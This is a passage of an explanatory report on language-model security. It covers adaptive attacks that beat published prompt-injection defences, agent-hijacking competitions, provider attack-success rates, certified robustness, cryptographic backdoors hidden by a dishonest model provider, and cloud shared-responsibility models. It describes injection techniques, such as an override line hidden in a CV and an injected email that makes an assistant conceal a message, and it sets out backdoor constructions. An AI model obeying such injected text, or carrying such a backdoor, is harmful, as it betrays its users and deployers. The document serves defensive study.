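Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are text-based attacks on language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

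The researchers' methods all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. In some experiments the attacker was a language model trained to improve at the task, and in others it was a program that repeatedly altered promising texts. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

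Some of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a step that the assistant had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the malicious action appears to be part of fulfilling that request.

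Training a model on examples of attacks did not work much better. Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks also got past separate detectors that screen text, succeeding more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against a fourth. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request and compares its actions in the two runs. Attacks beat it 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

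The defences had scored much better in their original tests mainly because those tests used attacks that weren't designed against them. Many developers reused public lists of jailbreaks and injections that had worked on older models. Others ran automated attacks from earlier research, unchanged and with little computing power. When developers also train a defence on attacks like those in the test, a good score may show only that the model recognises them. The retailer would make the same mistake if it tested its refund assistant only on last year's scams. Researchers had already seen this problem with image classifiers, where simple variations on known attacks regularly broke published defences.

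Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed their attackers plenty of computing power. When attacking detectors, they also gave the attacker the detector's confidence score, which a real service might not reveal. These success rates are therefore not the chance that an ordinary criminal would get through. But human participants, who had less feedback, collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The tests differed between defences, so the figures cannot be used to rank them.

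Google had found a similar pattern with Gemini earlier in 2025. SecurityBrief reported that simple defences greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but worked less well against adaptive ones. Google DeepMind (2025) also trained Gemini on injections generated by an automated attacker, and said this significantly lowered the attack success rate with little effect on ordinary tasks.

### Competitions to hijack agents

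Public competitions test the models themselves against many motivated people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several model providers. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by making agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14, and participants had to get it to buy a gun. They could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in data it would read, and they did not know which company's model they were attacking.

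Almost 2,000 participants in the competition made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. They broke all 22 models, and did so for every type of violation. Indirect injections, a risk for a retailer whose assistant reads emails, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The average for both was 12.7%. Zou and colleagues calculated these rates per session, and a session can probably include several attempts, which would explain why the average is higher than 3.4%.

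They then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single attack produced violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and for most models ten attacks were enough to produce violations in nearly all scenarios. These figures describe an attacker who starts with attacks that have already worked. More capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but its resistance to attack had not improved in proportion.

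A successor competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), made the task harder. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also met certain conditions, usually that the answer gave the user no sign of what had happened. For example, an injected email might make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

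The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all 37. For every model, successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

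Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Most criminals emailing the retailer would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected message, although more skilled attackers could presumably exceed them. At a rate of 0.5%, an average of one in 200 different emails as good as the participants' attacks would work, unless the retailer had other safeguards.

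Attacks also transferred between language models, as they had between digit classifiers. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while none that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on a well-defended model and reuse them against weaker ones. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small wording changes.

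### Rates published by providers

Many providers test new models for prompt injection and publish the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the results varied widely with the conditions. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's testers failed in all 200 attempts to inject instructions in a restricted coding environment, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, that figure would have reached 98% after only 20 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

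The table gives these results beside later ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | Where the attack came from | Conditions | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding environment | 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 0% succeeded | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% succeeded | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 78.6% succeeded | VentureBeat |
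| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% succeeded | VentureBeat |
| A later Claude model | 129 browser environments | Rate per attempt, adaptive attacker, before safeguards | 31.5% succeeded | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.5 | One setting | Known attacks | Robustness score of 0.963 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% succeeded | Digital Applied |
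| GPT-5.6 Sol | Messages from the user | Attacks written by an OpenAI model | About 0.05% succeeded | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Content that the agent reads | Average over OpenAI's tests | 3.77% succeeded | TechRepublic |

The Claude Fable 5 figures come from a review of Anthropic's card by Digital Applied (2026), a company that advises engineering teams. The GPT-5.6 figures come from an August 2026 update described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find weaknesses in other models. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did slightly better than Sol on indirect attacks, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

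VentureBeat found that Google's model card for Gemini 3 said the company had taken measures against prompt injection but gave no success rate for attacks. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes the company's tests, in which automated attackers try to extract private information from conversations they have not seen. One attacker receives a probability score from Gemini after each try, much as Ilyas and colleagues used the scores from Google's image service. Outsiders would usually not get these scores, so providing them makes the test stricter.

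A buyer cannot use the table to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic looks worse partly because it published results for harder conditions. Its 31.5% comes from an attacker that adjusted to the model's behaviour in real time, while OpenAI's 0.963 measures resistance to known attacks. A higher score is also better on OpenAI's scale but worse on Anthropic's. Some rates are for one attempt and others for 200, and a rate measured with safeguards on is a poor guide for a deployer whose service lacks them. The companies also choose their own test scenarios, and some tasks are much easier to attack than others.

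Most of these tests also leave out long conversations, in which an attacker can rephrase a refused request or approach it gradually. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested such conversations on 15 hosted models from five companies. Many of the attacks were jailbreaks that sought content such as hate speech. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% for conversations, and the rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% to 73.3%. For three Amazon models, the rate was lower in conversations than for single messages. Switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%.

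### How much robustness has improved

The most reliable evidence of progress comes from running the same test on successive models. On Anthropic's coding test, the attack success rate fell from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Claude Fable 5. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

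In late 2026 Gray Swan began publishing its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data. On prompt injection, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models did almost as well, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In the 2025 competition's replay, ten attacks were enough to break most models in nearly every scenario. The best hosted models have clearly become much harder to hijack, though the size of the improvement is uncertain because the two tests used different attacks and tasks.

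Other models have not caught up. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time in the same test, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can download and run open models like Nemotron, and a platform provider may list them alongside much more robust models. A deployer who switches to a cheaper model could lose most of their protection without changing anything else.

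A newer model can be less robust than its predecessor from the same company. OpenAI's robustness score for prompt injection fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI found in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

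Outsiders can interfere with a model by triggering its safety refusals. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes an experiment by Tracebit, a company that sells decoy passwords and files to detect intruders. Its researchers told AI agents to explore a simulated company network, and hid text in a decoy that was meant to make the agents refuse to continue. The agents completed at least one of ten possible attacks in 91% of runs without the text and in 15% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 took full control of the network's cloud account in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it. The injected text helped the defenders here, but a hostile customer might be able to use the same method to stop the retailer's assistant from working.

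Better training has made successful prompt injections rarer, but language models still do not separate data from instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be mitigated as fully as SQL injection. Help Net Security reported that the agency thinks defenders can at best make such attacks less likely or less harmful.

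## Could a provider guarantee robustness even in principle?

A provider can prove that small changes to many photographs won't alter an image classifier's output, but nobody has found a comparable proof for a language model that accepts whatever an attacker writes. Customers also have to trust whoever trained the model, because a dishonest provider may be able to hide a flaw in it that no practical test will find.

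### Proofs for image classifiers

The most direct way to prove robustness would be to check every permitted change to an input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that this problem is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, so exact checking quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by turning the classifier into one that is easier to analyse. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives exactly how much protection this gives.

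Suppose the retailer's classifier f receives a photograph of intact goods. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the photograph and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. The smoothed classifier then runs f on all the copies and returns the most common answer.

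Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the photograph smaller than R can alter the smoothed answer, where:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. R is a distance. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value.

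If σ = 0.5 and f classifies 99% of noisy copies as "intact" and 1% as "damaged", the two terms are Φ⁻¹(0.99), about 2.33, and Φ⁻¹(0.01), about −2.33. R is then 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the photograph barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. Most of the copies that f might see after the change are ones it might also have seen before. However f works inside, an attacker who moves the photograph by a distance d cannot push the share of "intact" answers below:

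Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d / σ)

In the example, at least 63% of the noisy copies are still labelled "intact" after a change of size 1, so the answer stays the same. With a change of size 1.16, the share could fall to 50%, so the answer is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

A distance of 1.16 is small. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each one by only 0.76 of a brightness level out of 255. The certificate doesn't cover a shift of 4 levels in every value, which the ImageNet test on RobustBench allows and which adds up to a distance of about 6.1 in a photograph of this size. Nor does it cover a sticker of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each of their colour values by 100 levels, a distance of about 13.6.

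The provider cannot calculate p_A exactly, so it estimates a safe lower limit from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph, which took 110 seconds per photograph, and each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Answering without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

### The best certified results so far

Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test photographs that a model labels correctly, with a guarantee that holds up to a stated distance. The table gives results on ImageNet.

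| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified distance | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, less noise | 67% | 0.5 | 49% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Smoothing, more noise | 57% | 1.0 | 37% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model | 74.4% | 0.5 | 64.4% | Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model | 74.4% | 1.0 | 52.4% | Sun and colleagues |
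| LipNeXt, trained for small changes | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% | Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt* |
| LipNeXt, trained for larger changes | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

Much of the improvement since 2019 comes from diffusion models, which are good at removing noise and are used in many image generators. The system adds noise to each copy, cleans it up with the diffusion model, and classifies the result. Sun and colleagues used this older method as a baseline for their own, which chooses a noise level for each photograph. Their method certified 17% of photographs at a distance of 2.0, where the baseline in the table certified none, but it did worse than the baseline at 0.5 and 1.0. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a system that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion methods, though the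 diffusion methods still certify more ImageNet photographs.

LipNeXt, a network of two billion weights built by Hu and colleagues, certifies robustness without random noise. Every layer is strictly limited so that moving the network's input by some distance never moves its output scores by more than that distance. If the scores for the top two labels differ by a margin M, no input change smaller than M / √2 can swap them. A margin of 1 therefore certifies a distance of about 0.71. The network needs only one run per photograph, and its certificates have no sampling error, but the strict limit lowers accuracy considerably.

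A customer could in theory certify a rented classifier without the provider's help. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing works on any classifier without modification, since it needs only the classifier's answers. The customer could remove the noise from each noisy copy of a photograph before sending it to the service. But at a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per query, certifying one photograph with 100,000 queries would cost $100. The certificate would also stop being valid when the provider changed the model.

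### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a model can receive a certificate for an answer that is confidently wrong.

This matters because a service sees only the photograph that arrives. Suppose a fraudster has already altered a picture of intact goods enough to make the classifier answer "damaged". The service may then certify that further small changes would not alter this answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position* that a certificate cannot tell a customer whether someone has tampered with an input. The retailer is protected by the certificate around the original photograph, which the service never sees. The retailer can only infer from tests on unaltered photographs how often such protection is likely to exist.

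Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who learns that no change smaller than 1.16 will work can skip those changes and start with larger ones. A provider that returned a certified distance with every answer would therefore give useful information to anyone with an account, much as prediction services did with their confidence scores. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

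The software that issues certificates can also contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers checked a certification program with formal methods and found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded on an even larger share of the set. A common error is to underestimate how strongly the network amplifies changes, which makes every certified distance too large.

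### Why the proofs do not carry over to language models

Smoothing requires making small random changes to an input and measuring the attacker's change. Both are possible with colour values because they are numbers that can change slightly. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adding 0.1 to a word is meaningless. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason the usual noise does not work for language models. The framework instead leaves the system prompt fixed and randomly removes parts of the user's query.

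Researchers can count edits instead of measuring distances. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies that a text classifier will keep its answer if an attacker changes no more than a stated number of tokens. This is a proof, but the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from "do not refund this order" changes one word and reverses the instruction, so a model that kept its answer would be wrong. A customer could also reword a complaint completely without changing its meaning.

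The fraudster writes the whole email to the retailer, so there is also no original version to count edits from. A certificate that covers five changed words does not protect against someone who can add three paragraphs.

A change in a language model's answer is also harder to define than a change in a classifier's single label, because the model can phrase the same harmless reply in many ways. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which concerns attacks on training data, explains that a standard certificate would count any different word as a failure. Each word also affects the probabilities of all the words after it.

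Language models make a guarantee even harder because nearly all of them are transformers, whose central component, attention, has no fixed limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for older image networks.

SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks by making several copies of a prompt, randomly changing some characters in each, and combining the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumed that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. The success rates of two known kinds of attack fell gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper replaces the original guarantee with a probability based on these measurements. This probability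 is more realistic, but it depends on how known attacks behave, so it does not cover an attack that works differently.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Someone might hope to prevent prompt injection by design, without measuring changes to the input, as programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. When a customer looks up an order, the retailer's website sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the customer's text separately as a value for the gap. The database never treats that value as a command, whatever it contains.

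*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 warning by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. It gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model predicts each token from the request and the CV together, so nothing in its design stops the hidden line from influencing the result as an instruction would.

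Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give it less weight, or try to detect injections. David C sees these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. The argument is based on how current models work, not on a mathematical proof, so somebody might yet design a model that handles the two separately.

AWS's *Prompt injection security*, a guide for users of its Bedrock model service, makes the comparison that David C rejects, describing prompt injection as an application-level concern similar to SQL injection. AWS says that it supplies secure database engines while customers are responsible for preventing SQL injection, and that Bedrock customers are likewise responsible for preventing prompt injection.

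The comparison is partly right, since in both cases the customer writes the software that combines trusted and untrusted text. But a database supplier also gives its customers parameterised queries, which solve the problem when programmers use them correctly, and AWS has no equivalent for prompts. Its guide recommends parameterised queries, which would protect a database that the retailer's assistant searches but would not stop the assistant from following instructions in an email. The guide also suggests removing special characters from input. This can help against SQL injection, which often relies on quotation marks, but an injected prompt can be written in ordinary English. Elsewhere AWS says its own filters can be a highly effective control against prompt injection, but it also advises customers to add further layers of defence.

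No filter that looks for known attacks can guarantee to stop prompt injection, because an attacker can rephrase the same instruction in endless ways.

The best reply to the NCSC's argument is that a model can learn a distinction that nobody built into it. Developers train models to give the deployer's system prompt priority over the user's message, and both priority over text in a document. AWS notes that newer models differentiate between system and user prompts. Results are improving, as the falling attack success rate on Anthropic's coding test shows. People also receive instructions and information through the same senses, yet an experienced shop assistant does not hand over money just because someone sends a letter asking for it. If failures become rare enough, the lack of a strict boundary may matter little in practice.

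This reply is persuasive about risk, but it is not a guarantee. A correctly written parameterised query withstands the millionth attempt as well as the first, whereas a model with a low failure rate may still fail against someone who keeps trying. David C would accept that the rate can fall, but recommends designing systems to assume that some attacks will succeed, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

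Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully protect the retailer. An assistant that ignored every instruction in the fraudster's email would still have to assess the claim that a supervisor had approved the refund. It has to act on what customers report, since a broken parcel is a good reason for a refund, but a false report can be worded exactly like a true one.

### Hidden backdoors from a dishonest provider

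The difficulties so far arise even when the provider is honest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a dishonest provider. They imagined a bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on past applications that Snoogle has not seen, and finds nothing wrong. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor. With a secret key, Snoogle can work out how to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

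Their first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. Snoogle adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another as a possible signature, and it overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the bank sees only normal behaviour. To find an application that the altered model treats differently from the original, the bank would have to forge a signature.

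This construction works with any classifier. It requires only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their existence is a basic assumption of modern cryptography. An expert who read the model's weights might notice the checker, but a customer who rents the model through an interface never sees them.

The second construction stays hidden even from an expert who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer is made of random numbers that don't change in training. Snoogle runs the agreed program on the agreed data, and cheats only by picking these numbers from a distribution that looks like ordinary random noise but contains a pattern linked to the key. Adding the key to any application reverses the sign of every quantity that the first layer passes on, which reverses the decision. To tell the rigged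 numbers from ordinary random ones, the bank would have to solve lattice problems, which are the basis of much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

Someone who has seen many applications altered with the signature method still cannot alter a new one. The random-number method lacks this protection because the alteration is the key, so anyone who compares a single application before and after the change can reuse it.

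The same reasoning explains how a model can seem robust when every input has an adversarial example. Suppose a training method produces models with no adversarial examples, and Snoogle has an undetectable backdoor for that method. Snoogle can then deliver a model in which a small change to any input will alter the answer. A practical test that passed the honest models but failed Snoogle's would make the backdoor detectable, so every practical test must give both the same result, apart from a negligible difference. The bank's testers could search for adversarial examples for years and find none, because they don't have the key.

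Certificates such as those from smoothing still hold no matter who trained the model. If the bank smooths Snoogle's model, changes to the input below the certified size cannot alter the smoothed model's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a similar method as a defence, but note that Snoogle could respond with a backdoor that uses larger changes. Adding enough noise to block those might make the model useless on honest applications.

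### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Further training by the bank may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to modify any neural network so that ordinary training leaves its weights, and so any backdoor, unchanged. The bank might at least become suspicious when its training had no effect.

The bank could instead demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed training program. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself or obtain proof that Snoogle chose them honestly. Producing these proofs takes considerably more computation than training alone. They also suit customers who know which program to run and are only renting computers, but many customers pay a provider because they lack that expertise.

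Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found that a customer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the model's weights. They drew on a technique that works out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. For example, suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule f, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To find f(x), the customer picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. An attacker who planted a trigger in x gains nothing, because the model never receives x and the random inputs are very unlikely to contain a trigger. The method works only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, and there is no reason to expect this of decisions about loans or refunds.

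Outsiders who can only tamper with training data are less dangerous than a dishonest provider. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that attackers plant only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such a backdoor works only if the model learns from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule for recognising triggers. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

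Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When a secret position in the text determined the trigger, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the trigger depended on a cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. Reconstructing the rule requires examples of real triggers, which can be hard to collect, and full access to the model, which a customer of a hosted service does not have. The result also does not apply to a provider that writes the backdoor directly into the weights or rigs the random numbers, as Snoogle did.

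Even an honest provider cannot prove that its model is free of backdoors by inviting customers to test it. None of this is evidence that any provider has planted such a backdoor.

### The provider does not know what each deployer has connected

Even with a better method of proof, a provider would have to specify what it was proving, and that depends on each deployer's product. David C describes the potential harm of a prompt injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools connected to the model. For the retailer, that means losing whatever money the assistant can pay out.

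The provider's computers receive the retailer's system prompt and a description of each tool, but not everything that determines whether an action is right, such as which employees may approve refunds or whether the payment system has its own limits. The same sentence can also be an attack in one product and a normal request in another. "Forward all my messages to this address" is a reasonable request from the owner of an email account, but a sign of an attack in a message from a stranger.

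Written rules do not fully solve this, because a provider cannot prove that a model will follow a rule whose meaning is unsettled. Suppose the retailer's system prompt allows refunds of up to $50 without a photograph, and a customer sends two emails that each claim $45 for items in the same order. Only the retailer can decide whether paying both would break the rule, and it may not have considered the question.

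Manufacturers of other products deal with unknown uses by limiting their guarantees to stated conditions, and a model provider could do the same. For an image classifier, it could publish the share of test photographs whose classification it can certify against changes up to a given size. For a language model, it could promise a maximum attack success rate in an agreed test with a fixed set of tools, although this would not cover attacks outside the test. It could also let an independent party verify how it trained the model, including where the random numbers came from.

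The retailer can get a firmer guarantee from ordinary software. If its payment system refuses every refund above $50 that an employee has not approved, the limit holds whatever the model outputs. The fraudster could still get smaller refunds, so the retailer would also need to cap the total.

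## How do providers and customers divide security duties, on paper and after an attack?

The retailer is plainly responsible for limiting refunds in its own payment software. It is less clear who should prevent the model from following instructions in a fraudster's email. Cloud companies address such questions in shared responsibility models, documents that divide security duties between the provider and the customer.

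According to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, these documents grew out of confusion about who was liable for a breach when organisations first moved their systems to the cloud. The provider usually secures the cloud itself, including the hardware and the software that lets many customers share it, while customers secure what they put there, such as their data, accounts and applications.

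The customer has fewer security duties when the provider manages more of the service. The customer has the most when renting computers (infrastructure as a service), fewer when building software on a managed service (platform as a service), and the fewest when using a finished application (software as a service). The retailer's assistant is in the middle group because it runs on a hosted model.

Responsibility for robustness is hard to assign to either party alone. The model provider determines how readily the model follows injected text, but the retailer determines which text reaches the model and what the model can do with it.

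### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft leave to the customer

In the Bedrock guide that compares prompt injection to SQL injection, AWS takes responsibility for the data centres, the network and Bedrock itself, and leaves the customer to prevent prompt injection. AWS supplies tools for this, but the customer has to switch them on. They include a guardrail for agents and a preliminary prompt that has a model judge whether a user's input is safe before the agent processes it.

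Bedrock offers models from Amazon and other companies, including Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. The guide refers customers to the model provider's documentation for advice on specific models, but lists no duties for that provider. In 2026 AWS wrote on its security blog that the choice of model affects security, and told customers to enforce authorisation independently of the model and require human approval for actions with serious consequences. This is sound advice, and only the customer can follow it. But a customer who follows all of AWS's advice still cannot repair a weakness in a model that another company trained.

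Google Cloud does not mention prompt injection, adversarial examples or model robustness when it describes the division of security duties for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google secures the infrastructure and the platform, responds to security events and maintains regulatory compliance. Customers must control access, keep their software images up to date, write secure code, test their applications regularly and watch for incidents. A customer could reasonably read "securing your own applications" as including defence against injected text, or assume that Google is responsible for Gemini's behaviour because Google trained it. Google does test Gemini against prompt injection, but it does not make clear who is responsible for defending against it.

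Microsoft is more explicit about attacks on models. It divides an AI application into three layers:

- The platform layer runs the model. Microsoft says this layer needs a safety system that filters harmful instructions on the way in and harmful content on the way out, and it lists jailbreaks among the things to filter. It has built such systems into Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts models for developers, and into Security Copilot, a finished product.
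- The application layer connects the model to users, data and other software. It needs a separate safety system to inspect the material that the application adds to a prompt and the model's dealings with plugins and data sources.
- The usage layer covers accounts, devices, policies and staff training.

As a general rule, whoever performs a task is responsible for its security. In its *Artificial Intelligence overview*, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the "full application stack" of finished products such as Copilot, including their safety systems. Customers who build on Azure are accountable for their own application safety systems and plugin configuration. Even Copilot's customers must make sure that somebody reviews its outputs. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products because these leave them with the fewest duties, though it also has a commercial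 interest in selling those products.

If the retailer used Azure instead of Bedrock, it would get some filtering from the platform but would still have to protect its assistant. Microsoft commits to running a safety system but does not state what share of attacks the system will stop.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance, has published a different division of duties. *Generative AI* (Manral, 2023) proposed that the provider of a hosted model should secure the model and its training data and supply some of the controls on prompts. For finished applications, Manral left "a lot of the prompt filtering" to the customer, whereas Microsoft takes on the safety systems itself. Microsoft's division is more practical, because a company that buys a finished assistant often cannot see or change the prompts that reach the model. Manral offered the proposal as an early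 attempt and asked for comments.

The Cloud Security Alliance has since produced an AI Controls Matrix, a list of security measures that organisations can use to check themselves and their suppliers. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the matrix distinguishes five groups: model providers, companies that supply the software coordinating models and tools, application providers, customers and cloud providers. The Alliance tells the first three groups to hire qualified outsiders to assess their systems every year, using methods that include adversarial testing. A model provider can meet this requirement by commissioning the tests, whatever the results.

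### The Coalition for Secure AI's five layers

CoSAI tried to settle the division of security duties for the whole industry with the framework introduced in the first section. CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on 26 May 2026. The contributors included staff from Cisco, Intel and Meta, and people from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell reviewed it. Their involvement does not commit these companies to the framework, since CoSAI states that the document does not necessarily represent its members' views.

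The framework divides an AI system into five layers. The business and usage layer covers the organisation's policies and the rules of its industry. The information layer covers data and who may use it. The application layer includes guardrails and connections to tools, the platform layer runs the model, and the model provider layer covers training and supplying models. Requirements pass down from the business layer, so a bank's regulatory duties, for example, would shape what it demands of an application developer and a model provider.

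CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. That party answers for the component, while others may be "responsible" for carrying out work on it or may support the work. The aim is to prevent the common argument after an incident in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team blames the model.

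CoSAI illustrates the rule with a customer-facing chatbot. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past its guardrails and obtain personal information from a connected database. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties:

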